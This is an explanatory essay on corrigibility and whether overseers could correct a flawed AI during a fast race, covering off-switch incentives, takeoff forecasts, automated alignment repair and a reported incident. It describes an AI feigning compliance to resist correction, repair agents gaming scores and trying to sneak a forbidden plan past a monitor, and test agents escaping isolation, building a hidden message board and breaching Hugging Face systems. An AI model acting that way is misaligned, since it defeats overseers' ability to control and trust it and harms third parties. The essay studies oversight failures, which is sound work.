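# Would Human Overseers Correct a Flawed AI During a Fast Race?

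## What is a correction window, and what must happen for it to be used?

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its overseers stop, change or retrain it without resisting or deceiving them. Its overseers are the people with the authority and means to stop it, whether a developer's staff, managers and board or a government. The idea is part of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers will probably get a powerful AI's goals wrong at first, and they want to be able to correct the mistake.

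The correction window is the time between the first detectable sign of a flaw in an AI and the point after which nobody can undo the harm. To use it, people have to notice the sign, halt the system and repair it before the window closes. They may have to do this during a race, a competition in which developers or states expect to lose something important if another reaches more capable AI first. A company that halts its best model during a race loses time to its competitors, whether or not the flaw turns out to be serious.

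### Why a flawed AI might allow only one attempt

Programmers can stop an ordinary program and rewrite it. An AI at or above human general intelligence might be able to prevent that, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that by default it would have a reason to. Suppose its goal is to maximise some quantity U, and its programmers discover that they should have asked for a different quantity, U*. The AI judges possible futures by how much U they contain, and a future in which it pursues U* contains less, so it rates the change as a loss, even if it understands that the programmers meant U* all along. It may then pretend to pursue U* until it is strong enough to pursue U openly.

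Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. It also preserves the programmers' power to correct it while it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any system it builds must be corrigible too.

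A small model in the same paper shows that adding an off-button does not produce such an AI. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent scores v if they leave the button alone, and c if they press it and the agent shuts down. Suppose a trick lowers the chance of a press by δ but reduces v by χ. The trick raises the agent's expected score whenever δ(v − χ − c) is greater than qχ, where q is the chance that the programmers would leave the button alone without the trick. As an invented example, let v be 10 and c be 0, and let the trick reduce v by 1 and cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. The agent expects a score of 5 without the trick and 8.1 with it, so it obstructs the programmers. If c is 30 instead, the agent gains by doing something alarming enough to make them press the button.

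Setting c equal to the best score available without a press removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. After any setback, shutting down scores better than carrying on. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where most of the paper's authors worked, describe this problem in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, extracts from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They held workshops on it with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea.

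If an AI resists correction and is strong enough to succeed, its developer has only one chance to align it, because the AI will keep whatever goals it has when it becomes able to defend them. Diagnosing errors after that point does not help, since the developer cannot correct them.

### Why a correctable AI seems to allow trial and error

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) describes engineers' usual method as a loop in which they try a design, see what goes wrong, and repeat until it works. He thinks people probably survive if this loop can handle AI alignment, and that in worlds where AI kills them, the loop has generally failed for some reason. Corrigibility is meant to keep the loop running for systems that could otherwise break it.

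Another essay called *Corrigibility*, by the researcher Paul Christiano (2017), makes the best-known case that this could work. He uses the word broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Such an AI need not share their values exactly. He argues that even if it knows only roughly what they want, it knows that they would like the approximation to improve, so it will tend to build successors that fit their preferences more closely. A developer who gets close enough has landed in what Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction", where small errors need not be fatal, though many people think they would be.

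He also thinks the first approximation is fairly easy to get. An AI does not need a detailed model of a person to predict that she wants her robot to turn off when she presses the button, or that she does not want it to lie to her. But he grants that some small changes to an AI would still make it lose its corrigibility, and that corrigibility learned in training does not adequately protect against failures of that learning.

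Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, turned the idea into a training proposal in 2024 called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, describes a plan to train an AI with no moral values and only one objective, deferring to human control, by rewarding behaviour such as shutting itself down or surrendering power. Harms's reason for hope resembles Christiano's. He wrote that almost-corrigible AIs "will assist, rather than resist, being made more corrigible", so their makers can improve them step by step (quoted in Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, 2025).

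Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reasons in a similar way but also wants Claude to have other values. Its 2026 constitution, which describes the character and priorities it wants Claude to have, ranks not undermining human oversight very high because training may go wrong. If training has given Claude a bad value, people can still find and change it, as long as Claude lets them.

A correctable AI accepts bad corrections too. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a critic's complaint that an AI which does not fight attempts to turn it evil is easy to turn evil. The post still argues that AIs should let humans change their values. But the complaint points to a real drawback of corrigibility, which is that good behavior depends much more on the judgement of whoever oversees the AI and less on the AI's own values.

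### Six steps from a flaw to a repair

Permission to correct an AI achieves nothing until somebody uses it. Six things have to happen, each conditional on those before it.

1. The AI permits correction. It does not block, evade or deceive the people who try to change it.
2. The flaw shows. Some sign of it appears in the AI's behaviour, its test results or its internal workings while the harm is still reversible.
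3. Someone notices in time. A warning in a log that nobody reads until the damage is permanent does not count.
4. The overseers choose to stop. A stop is any halt of an AI's training, testing or use, whether for hours or for good. The engineer who saw the sign may lack the authority to order one, and the managers who have the authority may prefer to carry on.
5. The repair removes the flaw and not only its symptom. That may take several rounds of correction, each a cycle of diagnosing the flaw, repairing or retraining the model, and testing it again.
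6. The overseers finish before a rival's system makes the repair irrelevant. Their allowance is their lead, the time they could stand still before the nearest rival caught up.

The chance of success is the product of the six probabilities. The figures in this table are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

| Case | AI permits correction | Overseers choose to stop | Each of the other four steps | Success |
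|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful AI, willing overseers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Correctable AI, willing overseers | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Correctable AI, reluctant overseers | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Making the AI fully correctable, instead of correctable half the time, doubles the chance of success from 0.16 to 0.33. The chance would double whatever the other numbers were, but it can still be low if the overseers rarely stop. If they stop only one time in five, a fully correctable AI gives them a chance of 0.08, half the 0.16 that willing overseers get with the less correctable AI.

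In real cases, these numbers would affect one another. An AI that reports its own broken safeguards, as Soares and colleagues require, makes flaws more likely to show and people more likely to notice them, so progress on corrigibility should also raise some of the later numbers. But it could lower one of them, because managers who believe they can always correct the AI next month have less reason to stop it today.

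Overseers may also get several chances at the same decision. If they face it five times within the window and stop with a probability of 0.2 each time, the probability that they stop at least once is 0.67, and the 0.08 in the table rises to about 0.28. This assumes the five decisions are independent, which is optimistic because whatever kept a company from stopping in March is probably still there in April. The window must also be long enough for five decisions, which depends on how fast AI capabilities rise.

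### Can people repair a flaw that they cannot recognise?

Gillen and Wentworth think the chain breaks at the repair, however willing the overseers are.

Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, compares developing AI to building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear but can be tested only on a lake. The builder can find and fix leaks and drag on the lake, but has to use theory to predict the effects of storm loads and corrosion and strengthen the hull to withstand them. AI developers, he argues, test a model while it has little control over its situation, has learned little from its own experience and has not thought about how to improve itself. All of this will have changed by the time the model has helped to run ten large research projects and has redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval. The developers have no comparable theory for predicting what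 will fail.

He gives an example from human psychology. A person may behave well because they want the approval of an imagined mentor, whom they consult only when they think the mentor knows more than they do. As they learn, they consult the mentor less and eventually stop. Nobody who observed their early conduct would have seen the flaw, and they might not have known about it themselves.

The way developers train models makes such flaws harder to find. The easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. The behaviour goes away, but the developer doesn't learn whether the training also removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the tests. If the cause remains, the developer has destroyed the evidence of it. Gillen concludes that the iterative path is almost certain to fail. He bases this on imagining, in detail, designs that would pass every available test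 and go wrong later, and he concedes that this kind of search could overstate the risk.

Wentworth thinks the problem is the overseers' own understanding. In *Any corrigibility naysayers outside of MIRI?*, a discussion Harms opened on the forum LessWrong in 2025, he points out that people will make mistakes in the training data, and that a capable system will learn to predict those mistakes instead of what the people intended. This hardly matters in mathematics, because anyone can check a proof. But nobody yet understands corrigibility well enough to check it, so the faults that survive training will be the ones that look correct to the people checking. Time to test and adjust then doesn't help with the hardest parts, which the developer must still get right on the first attempt.

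Harms replied that an AI trained on situations like those in the laboratory might behave well enough there for people to test and refine it, perhaps with its help. He suggested that the central disagreement is whether iteration can fix a half-corrigible AI. His *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) develops this reply. It imagines an AI equal to about a thousand fast and very clever people, under a wise and cautious overseer, with specialists probing its internals and setting traps for it. He put the chance of doom at 25% from a sudden jump in capability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. The chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms called this thinking out loud. He and Wentworth agree that the attempt would probably fail, but disagree about whether anyone can know that it would.

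They also differ over what a test can prove. Harms wrote that a teacher cannot see into a pupil's head, but if the pupil solves harder and harder equations with the teacher out of the room, the teacher has evidence that the pupil knows algebra. Wentworth answered that people who infer something hidden from something visible are usually wrong about how the two are connected, so they have only about an even chance of revising their opinion in the right direction. Training cannot directly reward a model for searching for its own hidden schemes, only for producing text that sounds like such a search.

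Harms, who made the proposal, has since moved towards his critics. He still thinks corrigibility is the least bad target, but he now expects the cycle of noticing and fixing flaws to stop working early unless developers acquire a much better theory of how such minds work. This makes 0.8 look high for repairing a system that can redesign itself. His argument applies less to flaws that people can already recognise and trace to a cause.

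It also gives overseers more reason to stop. If a quick patch is likely to hide the flaw, a short pause for retraining is not enough. Gillen says developers must choose between continuing to iterate and stopping until they can engineer corrigibility that lasts, and he does not expect them to choose well. He thinks the most likely outcome is that worrying but ambiguous evidence appears, the developer retrains the model until the evidence fades, and then gives the model more freedom.

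Harms asked whether a corrigible superintelligence was possible "if the planet was united around that goal and being very careful", and his longer reply also set aside politics and race dynamics. One participant in the LessWrong discussion expected the people in charge to be "maximally stupid and irresponsible when it counts". Harms's own list of things that could ruin a corrigible AI includes political fights over who controls it and overseers who push it to learn too fast. The following sections assume that the AI permits correction and examine what the people overseeing it would do.

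## How many rounds of correction would fit into a fast takeoff?

Even if an AI permits correction, its overseers must stop it before it does permanent harm and finish repairing it before a rival overtakes them. Stopping it helps only with the first deadline, because other developers keep training their own models in the meantime.

### The harm clock and the rival clock

The harm clock starts when the correction window opens. Let N be the time people need to notice the first sign of a flaw, D the time they need to decide, and H the length of the window. They act in time only if

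N + D < H.

The rival clock starts at the stop. Let L be the lead and R the length of one round of correction. The number of complete rounds is

n = ⌊L / R⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A developer halfway through a round when the rival catches up may have a changed model, but it has no tested one.

A developer with a 17-week lead could complete two six-week rounds of correction, with five weeks left over. A six-week lead would allow only one round. If each repair has an even chance of working and the attempts are independent, the developer has a 75% chance of succeeding with two rounds and a 50% chance with one.

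A developer has to stop a flawed model before it does damage and repair it before a rival catches up, and spare time for one doesn't help with the other. Even with a year's lead, a developer that reads its logs once a week can't prevent damage that an agent does in an afternoon. If the rival is six weeks behind, the developer has only six weeks for the repair, even if it halts the model within a minute. Time spent noticing the flaw and deciding what to do doesn't reduce the lead, since the developer is still training its own models, but the flawed model keeps running during that time.

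A fast takeoff also shortens the leader's lead in weeks, even if the capability gap stays the same, because rivals close that gap sooner. Suppose the best rival model can handle tasks half as long as the leader's. If rivals double their task length every four months, the leader can pause for about 17 weeks before they catch up. If they double it every month, the leader has just over four weeks, which is too short for a six-week round of correction.

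### How fast is AI improving now?

Task length, also called the time horizon, is the most common way to measure this speed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of about four months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

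If the length of task a model can do doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks without a stop. A model that could do an eight-hour job can then do a ten-hour one. With a one-month doubling time, the factor is about 2.6, and the model can do a 21-hour job. The one-month rate is an assumption about a takeoff and is much faster than either measured rate.

Task length is a poor measure of danger, though. It measures how much work a model can finish, but the harm a model does also depends on its goals, access and skills. A 30% gain in task length may leave one model no more dangerous than before, while another model with the same gain may become able to break out of its test environment.

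The measure has technical faults too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who relies on it heavily, lists several in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on shorter ones. Because of the way METR fits its curve, a model can improve on some tasks and still get a shorter horizon. Nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's researchers, and Kokotajlo suggests anything from a month to a hundred years. He also feared that METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost much more to create and to time people on. By May 2026, METR was already calling its results above 16 hours unreliable.

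### Would AI research by AI make progress faster still?

Most forecasts of a fast takeoff rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The best-known example is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. *Takeoff Forecast* starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its median estimate is that superintelligence would follow about a year later, with wide error margins and assuming that the computing power for training does not grow.

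For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need on their own and how much AI would speed them up. Each doubling of that speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 12 weeks, the second would take 8.4 and the third 5.9, which is less than a six-week round of correction.

They and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025. The new one accounts better for ideas getting harder to find and for experiments needing computing power, and it lets the supply of computing power grow. They also used it to test whether AI's judgement about which experiments to run could drive a takeoff by itself. In the median case it could not, because each doubling took 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings got faster.

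With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it does so in under three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast takeoff goes than on when it starts.

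Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought, studied how fast a "software intelligence explosion" would be, in which AIs improve themselves faster and faster without more computing power. According to the AI Futures Project, they relied mainly on how quickly the computing power AI needs for a given performance has fallen, then adjusted that rate upwards because better software also makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project prefers to estimate research judgement directly. So the two groups disagree about what to extrapolate as well as about the numbers, and neither can test its choice until AI does most of the research.

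In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues checked whether the feedback is strong enough yet for a self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, after one pass through this loop, to a further improvement of more than 1%.

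Three numbers, multiplied together, give the strength of the loop.

- The return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort that goes into research have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. Capability here is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the score rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7.
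- The gain in research effort from one more point on the index is the number nobody has measured properly.

The product exceeds 1 only if the last number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear advantage. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point over those 16 points, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

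But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the authors think the return has been rising. If it had risen in a straight line from zero, the latest value would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. This also assumes the fourfold figure is right, so it is weak evidence that a takeoff has begun, but it shows that the 9% average doesn't rule one out.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Computing power may be the main obstacle to a fast takeoff. Some algorithms help only in larger training runs, and a thousand automated researchers are not much use if they have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Data and money may also run short. Developers fund growth largely through investment, and the economy may not grow fast enough to support it.

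Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could fade. Suppose training a model requires two steps, each using half of the computing power, and AI becomes very good at improving only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, the total required would only halve. AI may likewise advance quickly at work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, but remain slower at finding the ideas that would let models learn in unfamiliar settings.

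METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) builds much of this caution into a model with deliberately conservative assumptions and eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out any assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling of task length is than the last, which could by itself move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In the median result, AI does more than 99% of AI research in late 2032. These assumptions delay very fast progress, but most of the simulations still reach between 300 and 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

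These arguments make a long takeoff more likely, but they give less reason to expect a short lead to last. A burst of progress that stalls after six months could still let a rival close a 17-week gap in four weeks. Progress can also be fast without being self-sustaining. Task length has been doubling every few months while developers added chips and staff, and it can keep doubling while they continue to add them.

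A long takeoff doesn't make the lead longer either. A year contains eight six-week periods, but a developer with a six-week lead can pause development for only one of them before losing that lead. It could use the others for corrections if its rivals paused too, or if it could repair one model while developing another. A slower takeoff does give people more time between signs of trouble and to write rules before they need them.

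### How long does a round take?

These examples assume that a round takes six weeks, which might mean one week for diagnosis, two for retraining and three for evaluation. Experiments give some idea of the shortest possible times for some of these steps, at least when people already know what the flaw is and how to measure it.

Retraining can be quick. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that one attempt to fix a small model took about 30 minutes on a single processor. Finding a good method took longer, up to 48 hours for small models and a week for two larger ones. With an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the search took about 60 hours, including the time to train and test more than 50 candidate repairs.

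Diagnosis is the hard part of correction, and it is harder to time. The ten failures chosen for the study were familiar and already had tests. A developer that finds something new in a log has to work out whether it is an accident or a tendency, what sets it off and how to measure it. Until then, the developer has nothing to train against, or at least cannot tell whether the training worked.

Evaluation gets slower when failures are rare or appear only in long tasks. Suppose a flaw shows up once in every 1,000 runs and each run lasts two days. To be 95% confident that a repair has brought the rate below that, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. The test takes 60 days if the developer can do 100 runs at a time, and six days if it can do 1,000. More computing power can't shorten the test to less than two days, the length of a single run, and this minimum rises as models take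 on longer jobs. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may appear only in work that lasts for days.

Governments can lengthen either D or R. If stopping the model requires a government order, the wait for that order is part of D, and the model keeps running in the meantime. If restarting it requires government approval, the review is part of R. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that Congress can take several years to act and that the first measures governments are now taking are at least a year out of step with AI. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. A legislature that starts work when a flaw appears will almost certainly finish after both periods have ended.

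Amodei wants the law to give the government the power, in advance, to block any model that fails safety tests. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain size for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Developers would also have to report serious incidents promptly. His example is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

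An agency that already has these powers needs no new law, so it could decide much faster than Congress. It might still be slow. Amodei complains that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval system. But an agency could halt every developer in its country at once, so no domestic rival would gain ground during the halt, though foreign rivals still could.

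### Can AI do the repairs?

If AI shortens the lead by doing AI research, it might also shorten each round of correction by speeding up alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether models could give alignment researchers the same help they already give the people building the next models. The company had some early evidence that they could. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that, with very little human help, reduced familiar failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that AI agents beat human researchers at working out how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

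The August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner is the most direct test of faster repair. They first published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then changed the title, replacing "reliably" with a narrower claim about failures that people already understand well. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests.

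For each failure, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model. Other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the five then proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model and sent it to a separate evaluator. All five could see the results on a shared forum and leaderboard. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or see any test questions.

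Each repair was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one. This was averaged over three to five benchmarks in a way that gave a repair zero overall if it failed to improve the model on any one of them. The researchers also rejected any repair that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that uses multi-turn conversations designed to provoke such behaviour. Training against only one benchmark did not produce a fix that transferred to other benchmarks.

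The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose repairs for seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea helped without harming the model's other abilities. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair. The people couldn't see how their ideas performed and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck could have raised the score. But a developer in a hurry would use the agents this way, and they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

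A repair could also leave much of the failure in place. When the researchers removed different parts of the system to compare how well it repaired sycophancy, even the complete versions closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. These were single runs, but they suggest that a repair can count as a success in this study and still fall far short of what a developer would want before using a dangerous model again.

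The trial on Claude Opus 4.8 was closer to a real emergency. Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of the company's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only 2,400 training examples, it raised the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the same kind of audit guided the search and supplied the final score, the result partly measures how well Sonnet 5 learned to satisfy that audit. Anthropic also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a repaired model might well go through next.

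If a developer could fix a known failure in its best model in 60 hours (2.5 days), the assumed six-week round would change as follows. Only that retraining time comes from the experiment.

| | By hand | With automated repair |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1 week | 1 week |
| Retraining | 2 weeks | 2.5 days |
| Evaluation | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Whole round | 6 weeks | 4.4 weeks |
| Rounds in a 17-week lead | 2 | 3 |
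| Rounds in a six-week lead | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds in a four-week lead | 0 | 0 |

Automation makes retraining more than five times as fast, but the whole round is only 1.4 times as fast. This gives the developer with the long lead time for a third round but doesn't give those with short leads any extra rounds. To help developers with short leads, AI would also have to speed up diagnosis and evaluation. Chen and colleagues propose some ways to do this. For example, a tool could turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test for it, and models could predict which repairs will work so that developers can skip unpromising experiments.

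Rivals have AI researchers too. If AI makes rivals s times as fast and makes a round of correction k times as fast, the number of rounds becomes

n = ⌊(k / s) × (L / R)⌋,

with L and R at their old values. A developer that had two rounds in 17 weeks, and whose rivals now move four times as fast, must complete each round nearly three times as fast to keep both. Automated alignment research adds rounds only when it speeds up repair by more than automated AI research speeds up the competition.

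### Can a suspect model help to repair itself?

A developer that finds a serious flaw in its best model may have no good candidate to fix it. The flawed model is probably the developer's most capable AI researcher. A closely related model, trained on similar data with similar methods, may have the same flaw and be unable to detect it. An older model may be more trusted but may not understand the newer one well enough to fix it. People are the slowest option, and they did worse than the agents on these tasks.

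In the Opus 4.8 trial, the repairs were made by Sonnet 5, a related model that is slightly weaker. It scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. That small gap is encouraging if developers can always have a trusted model within two points of their best one. In a fast takeoff, the weaker model might fall further behind while people were still deciding whether to trust it.

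The agents in the main experiments also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Ten built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer, one of them reasoning that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. But the agents were copies of Opus 4.8, which also approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 didn't recognise. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

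A corrigible AI would not sabotage its own repair, but it could still make honest mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways automated alignment research could fail. The AI may sabotage the work. It may fail to find a solution, in which case the developer at least knows it has failed. Or its research may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AIs detect, so the developer wrongly believes the next model is safe.

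They expect undetected errors because much of alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly to avoid this problem, since they could judge each repair by fixed benchmarks rather than opinion. This makes automated repair easier to trust for failures that people can already measure, but it helps much less with failures they can't measure, where Wentworth's objection about unrecognised mistakes still applies.

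Undetected errors also make extra rounds less valuable. Suppose each repair works half the time, and the tests catch every repair that fails. Two rounds then give a 0.75 chance of success, and unlimited rounds make success certain. Now suppose the tests catch only one failed repair in five. The other four times, the developer believes the model is fixed, puts it back into use and never begins another round. Two rounds then give a 0.55 chance of success, and unlimited rounds raise it only to 0.56.

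## How quickly have people noticed and stopped AI agents that broke their limits?

Whether people stop a flawed AI before it does permanent harm depends on how quickly they notice the first sign of a problem and then decide to act. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 68 days after the agents' first irregular message to one another and eight days after they first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

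Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company's own account of what its staff did, which ends with a table of events timed to the minute. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, also investigated, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the decisions of May and June. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's report for containing none of its employees' reasoning. For most dates it is clear what the staff did, but their reasons have to be inferred.

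### What did OpenAI's staff know before the attack?

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on an internal service for distributing software, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet without permission. The researchers running the training could presumably have stopped it, but OpenAI gives no sign that any of them had seen the notes during those two weeks.

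Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but training continued. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom it told, or whether it could have stopped the training. The team most likely did not understand how serious the behaviour was, though it may have understood and had no clear way to report it.

The next warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. They also saw that the agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying it was unnecessary.

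This is the clearest case in the record of people choosing to let an agent continue. They had noticed the sign and traced it to a particular run, and those whose advice counted let the run go on. They may have misread the sign, because ExploitGym asks models to attack software, and signs of an attack could have looked like the test working as intended. The responders also didn't know that the agents had taken administrator control of the service the evening before, which staff did not discover until 5 July. OpenAI doesn't say who made the final decision. Its plan for preventing another incident includes clarifying who decides whether to pause or end such activity, which suggests that this was unclear in June.

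Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The security team investigated the next day, found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The security team had the authority to act and used it within a day, but it treated the problem as a software vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it only eight days earlier. The obstacle was understanding, since the leaders lacked knowledge that others in the company already had.

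The repair held for just under two days, until agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They had a new message board that afternoon. OpenAI had trained these models while the first board existed, so the quick rebuild of the service erased the old messages without changing what the models had learned to do.

This also makes it doubtful that stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the attack by itself. If the staff had then patched the service and restarted two days later, the agents might well have found another way out, as they did in July. The staff would have had to keep the run stopped until somebody understood the agents' behaviour.

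### Who noticed the attack?

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The researchers running the evaluation could have ended it, but OpenAI's monitoring did not alert them, as Forlini reports, so the obstacle was again noticing what the agents were doing.

The evidence was plain in the reasoning these models write out as they work. One agent noted that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky" while it weighed whether to continue. At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored the reasoning of models doing internal coding work and largely left out research runs like this one. OpenAI believes the monitor it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made that estimate after it knew what to look for, so the monitor might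 do less well against something new.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected it "earlier this week", so detection probably took between two and five days. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

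OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, but they still did not know that the runs were connected to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

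### How long did it take to stop everything?

The first stops came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, a short time compared with the two months before it. In those hours, the agents still read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and took control of the machine hosting the software service.

Stopping the rest took ten more days.

- On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all.
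- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and had locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which was still in light use.

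Executives were receiving regular reports by this time, so a lack of authority probably doesn't explain the delay. The last item looks like a problem of noticing, since staff cannot shut down a copy they have not found. OpenAI does not explain why the 25 July stop came five days after it connected its agents to the attack, and some of that delay may have been deliberate. It later paused training on other models too.

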